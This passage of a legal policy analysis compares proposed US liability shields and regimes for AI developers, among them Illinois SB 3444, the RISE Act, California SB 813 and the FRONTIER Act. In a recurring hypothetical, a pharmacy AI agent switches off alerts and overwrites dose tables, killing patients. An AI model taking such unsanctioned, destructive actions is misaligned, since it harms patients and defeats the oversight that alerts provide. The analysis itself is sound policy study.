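The directive would almost certainly not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even if the attack had happened in Europe after the directive took effect. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI had not yet put one of the models it was testing on the market. A European court could still hear a claim under other national laws, but Hugging Face would not get the help with evidence that the directive gives to individuals.

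## Should compliance protect an AI company from lawsuits?

An AI developer that obeys every safety law can still lose a lawsuit if a jury decides it was careless. Several American bills would change this by protecting developers that publish safety documents or pass an outside assessment. They include Illinois SB 3444, the federal RISE Act and early versions of California's SB 813. Such protection gives developers a reason to comply, but it can leave people without compensation for harm that a careful developer would have prevented.

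### Four levels of protection

Compliance can help a company in court in four ways, which run from weak to strong:

| Protection | What it does for a company that complied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury can consider the company's compliance and still find it careless | The usual rule in American courts |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise | SB 813 in May 2025 |
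| Affirmative defence | The company defeats the claim if it proves that it met certain conditions | SB 813 in March 2025, on one reading |
| Immunity | The company is not liable even if it was careless, unless an exception applies | SB 3444 and the RISE Act |

Safety rules normally set a minimum, so obeying them does not prove that a company did enough. Tarn could follow its own framework and still lose the lawsuit once the jury had read the engineer's memo.

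A rebuttable presumption has a limited effect in a negligence case because victims already have to prove carelessness. It matters more if the law demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Texas has a rebuttable presumption for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. A victim can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

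An affirmative defence shifts the argument from how careful Tarn was to whether it held a valid certificate, for example, which Tarn would have to prove. The memo would then matter only if it showed that Tarn had misled the certifier. Immunity has much the same effect, but a company can often use it to end a case before discovery produces anything like the memo.

The requirements for earning protection matter as much as the level of protection. Makers of approved medical devices are shielded from most claims only after a long federal review of the specific product, but an AI developer could earn some of the proposed protection by posting two documents on its website.

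### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers only from liability for "critical harms". These are incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. They must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it met three conditions:

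- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

Suppose Tarn sells its pharmacy agent, built on a frontier model, to a chain of hospitals. Tarn has published both documents and done everything its protocol promised. But it tested the agent for only two days, when a careful developer would have tested it for a month, so nobody at Tarn learned that the agent could switch off alerts. The agent overwrites dose tables across the chain, and 100 patients die.

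Tarn would probably owe the families nothing, because it was careless but not reckless. To win, Tarn would have to argue that its agent's actions would have been a crime if a person had done them, and the families would dispute this. That would be the main dispute in the case. If Tarn won, the families could still sue the hospitals and the contractor, since SB 3444 protects only the developer.

The threshold also means that if each family could otherwise win $5 million, Tarn would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Supporters of a shield could rightly reply that liability does little to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for, such as a pandemic, but the largest developers could pay $500 million. When Congress protected vaccine makers, it also created a fund for victims, which SB 3444 would not do.

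If Tarn's managers had read a memo like the engineer's, Tarn could lose its protection, because recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. But a judge might dismiss the families' claim before discovery if they had no other sign of recklessness. SB 3444 would also give Tarn a reason to discourage such memos, because it is harder to prove that a company ignored a danger it never investigated.

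The required documents would not guarantee much care. The protocol only has to summarise, at a high level, matters such as the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions. It must say whether the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer can say it won't. No official has to approve the protocol, and the developer can redact proprietary information without explaining why. The developer also doesn't need to publish anything new for a model it reasonably expects to be no more dangerous than one it has already evaluated.

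A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules. If a court decided that California's SB 53 was similar enough, developers could gain immunity in Illinois for obeying a law they already had to obey.

One option in SB 3444 is more promising. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify for immunity by letting a federal agency study and evaluate its models, and by letting the government release information about its evaluations of public models. Officials and the public might then learn things the developer would not have told them. But the developer would keep its immunity even if the agency concluded that a model was dangerous, provided the developer had not been reckless.

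PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a notable shift, since the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI later changed its position. Anthropic opposed the bill and argued in its June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) that complying with a federal safety law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour, which would leave compliance as only evidence of care.

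SB 3444 did not reach a final vote in the spring. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the state Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. In July, Illinois adopted SB 315, an AI safety law that requires annual audits.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in June 2025. It would protect AI developers that meet its conditions from lawsuits over ordinary errors, such as a false or incomplete answer, when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. For example, if a doctor used a diagnostic tool that gave a wrong answer, the patient could not sue the developer. The Act would override state law on this point, but patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

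The developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a *model card*, which describes the product's training data, tests, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Reckless developers would get no protection.

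These conditions are much more demanding than those in SB 3444. If a pharmacist had been using Tarn's agent, Tarn could have gained immunity only by warning pharmacists that the agent sometimes switched off alerts. A developer that discovered a serious new failure after release would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for any later harm the delay caused.

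*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Sen. Lummis's office, 2025) says the Act would not create "blanket immunity", because professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. That division of responsibility is reasonable when a doctor can spot the error. But if a doctor sensibly relies on a tool that its developer tested badly, the patient could not win against the doctor, who took reasonable care, or against the developer, which would be immune.

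Under the Act, developers also need to disclose only the failures they know about, so a developer that tested very little would have little to disclose. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those from other companies in the industry, which helps only if the industry's standards are good.

### How California's SB 813 changed

In California, Sen. McNerney's office presented SB 813 as a voluntary scheme. Private panels would write public safety standards and certify developers that met them, and certified developers would get some legal protection. A panel could withdraw certification from a developer that stopped meeting its standards.

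Under the 26 March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have chosen the private organisations that certified AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the effect of certification as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Pillsbury, a law firm, called it an affirmative defence against certain claims. Either way, a valid certificate could have defeated a claim without a jury deciding whether the developer had been careful.

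By 1 May, legislators had replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Tarn's families could have used the memo to rebut that presumption. In another version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 813*, a new state commission would have chosen the assessors, now called "independent verification organizations".

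Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill's official title, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still refers to independent verification organizations. A developer can show a jury a favourable assessment even if no law gives it special weight, so outside assessment can be useful in court without a safe harbour.

How much a jury should trust an assessment depends on who carried it out. The companion law, AB 1405, concerns a state register of AI auditors. A register can help people identify an auditor and check its record, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent of the developer that pays it.

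### The case for protection

A safe harbour would tell developers exactly what to do, removing the uncertainty about courts' standards that Kolstad and colleagues analysed. But this helps only if its conditions describe adequate care. Under SB 3444, a developer could be confident that a weak protocol would protect it.

Protection from lawsuits can also persuade developers to accept inspections that legislators are unable or unwilling to impose. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million and saves it $30 million in expected damages. The developer will seek certification, but it will then have less financial reason to take care. The certifier therefore has to prevent at least as much harm as the threat of lawsuits would have.

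Protecting developers from lawsuits in return for compliance could be a good bargain if victims rarely sued and the certifier made serious demands, but it is a poor one if the developer chooses a lenient certifier or the law already requires what the developer offers. Large developers have had to publish safety frameworks in California since January 2026, so SB 3444 would give many of them immunity for little extra work.

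The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less candid. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read a report may leave out the most useful information. Immunity would reduce this fear, but legislators can also protect the report from use in lawsuits without giving the company immunity.

### Keeping safety reports out of court

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports about errors and near misses to a specialised safety organisation. With limited exceptions, lawyers cannot obtain those reports through discovery or use them in a malpractice case. Patients can still get their medical records, question staff under oath and sue the hospital over an injury caused by a reported error.

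Under a similar law for AI, Tarn could send a frank account of the deaths to an independent safety organisation, and the families' lawyers could not show it to a jury. The lawyers could still demand the agent's logs and the engineer's memo, because Tarn had created both in its ordinary work. Tarn would have less reason to hide the incident but would still have to pay if other evidence proved it negligent.

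In the earlier calculation of when a company will report, expected lawsuits tripled the penalty needed to make silence unprofitable. If the privilege removed that effect, the necessary penalty would fall back to $200 million. The maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million, so the privilege would not make companies report without other pressure.

A company might abuse the privilege by sending damaging documents through the protected channel. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a hospital argued that the 2005 Act protected incident reports it had placed in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court ordered the hospital to hand them over, partly because state law separately required it to keep such records. An AI law would need an equally clear rule that a company cannot make an existing test result secret by attaching it to a safety report.

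The privilege also does not help staff recognise harm, and hospitals said that failure to recognise it was the main reason they missed events. HHS OIG concluded that the scheme had fallen short of producing national learning, which suggests that legal protection alone is not enough.

### Lower penalties for companies that report

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman considered companies that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing. A fixed penalty can discourage such a company from investigating itself, as Arlen had argued in 1994. But if the law excuses every company that monitors its staff well, those companies no longer pay for the harm their business causes.

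Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour *mixed regimes*, in which the company remains liable but pays less if it monitors, reports and cooperates. The reduction has to be large enough that the company gains by doing so, while the remaining penalty must still give it a reason to prevent harm.

The earlier example of a free safety test shows the difference between reducing liability and removing it. The test cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 2% but doubled the victims' chance of winning in court, to 60%, so the developer was better off skipping it and paying an expected $9 million in damages. Suppose the test also reveals a precaution that would cost $4 million and cut the chance of harm again, from 2% to 1%. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice under different reductions in damages for developers that test and report.

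| Reduction in damages | Lowest expected cost with the test | What the developer does | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Does not test | 3% |
| 30% | $8.2 million | Tests and takes the precaution | 1% |
| 100% | Nothing | Tests but skips the precaution | 2% |

With no reduction, testing and then taking the precaution would cost $10 million, so the developer prefers not to test. With a 30% reduction, the precaution saves $4.2 million in expected damages, slightly more than it costs. With full immunity, the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution, even though it would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

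Immunity works better than full liability in this example, which supports the view that protecting developers from lawsuits can make people safer. But the developer gets its immunity by running a useful test. If it could get the same immunity by publishing a vague protocol, it might neither run the test nor take the precaution.

Judges would struggle to choose the right reduction. In this example, any reduction between about 17% and 33% would work, but in a real case nobody would know the probabilities so precisely. Reducing damages also takes money from victims, whereas reducing a fine takes it from the state. Legislators could protect victims' compensation by lowering only fines or punitive damages for companies that report promptly.

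### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees in July.

The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets.

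In return, the federal government would get stronger powers than those states have. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. A continuing violation could cost $1 million a day, so a developer that hid an incident for 100 days after the deadline could owe $100 million. The Commerce Department could also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

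But developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, while the limits on state law would apply immediately. States could therefore lose their rules before the federal ones took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objects that the limits never expire. If the federal rules became outdated, states could not replace them.

The FRONTIER Act does not give developers immunity or create a new right for victims to sue. It preserves state laws that are "generally applicable" and do not target AI developers. These should include ordinary negligence law. LawAI, a research organisation, warns that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in bills that displace state AI laws. Negligence law is one of the easier cases to classify, since it applies to hospitals and car makers as well as AI companies.

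Still, courts can find that a federal law blocks a lawsuit even when its text does not say so. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) discusses *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. The federal law's preemption clause did not cover her claim. But regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would obstruct that policy.

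An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury should not find its precautions inadequate if they met federal requirements. Courts might reject this argument if the requirements were only a minimum, but Congress could settle the question by stating that compliance does not block lawsuits over the same harm. Anthropic's June framework recommends similar language, under which federal law would not displace common-law claims or override state law by implication.

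The Act does give near-total immunity to one group, the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not begin discovery until the assessor had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines.

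It is reasonable to give assessors some protection from lawsuits, because few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. The government could still revoke a careless assessor's licence, and victims could still sue the developer. But an assessor that expects repeat business from a developer needs a strong reason to deliver bad news, and the Act removes one such reason, the threat of being sued.

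### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and hire outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The firm's summary mentions no protection from damages claims, which is consistent with the June framework.

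The draft does more to limit orders that stop a model. To get such an order, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A family could therefore still claim damages, but a state might be unable to get an order to prevent another disaster. California is seeking an order that would require safer testing at OpenAI, and this could raise the same issue if it meant suspending a model until the company complied.

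Requiring a judge's approval has some merit. Anthropic's June framework listed it as one safeguard against abuse of power by officials. That month, the federal government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. A critic says the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

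Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any federal standard. The June framework had suggested that the government might license evaluators, rate them and assign them at random, and that evaluators might receive pooled funding. Those ideas are much closer to the changes that worked in Gujarat.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs told critics that the wording on state law was "not precise enough".

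### Senator Blackburn's draft and the White House framework

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, released in March 2026, would expand liability. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says it would create a federal duty for developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and a private right to sue. Developers and the businesses that use their systems would share liability, and developers could rely less on contracts in which customers waive their claims.

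The draft would override some conflicting state laws, including some claims over digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. But according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". This wording protects ordinary lawsuits more clearly than the FRONTIER Act does, because it names common law.

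Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published a legislative framework that pointed the other way. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* finds the two similar in overall direction but different on liability and preemption. The White House recommended that states should not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*

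Adopting that recommendation could block state-law claims like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even if a safer product might have prevented the crime. Under Blackburn's approach, a court could ask whether the developer should have foreseen the danger and what it did to reduce it.
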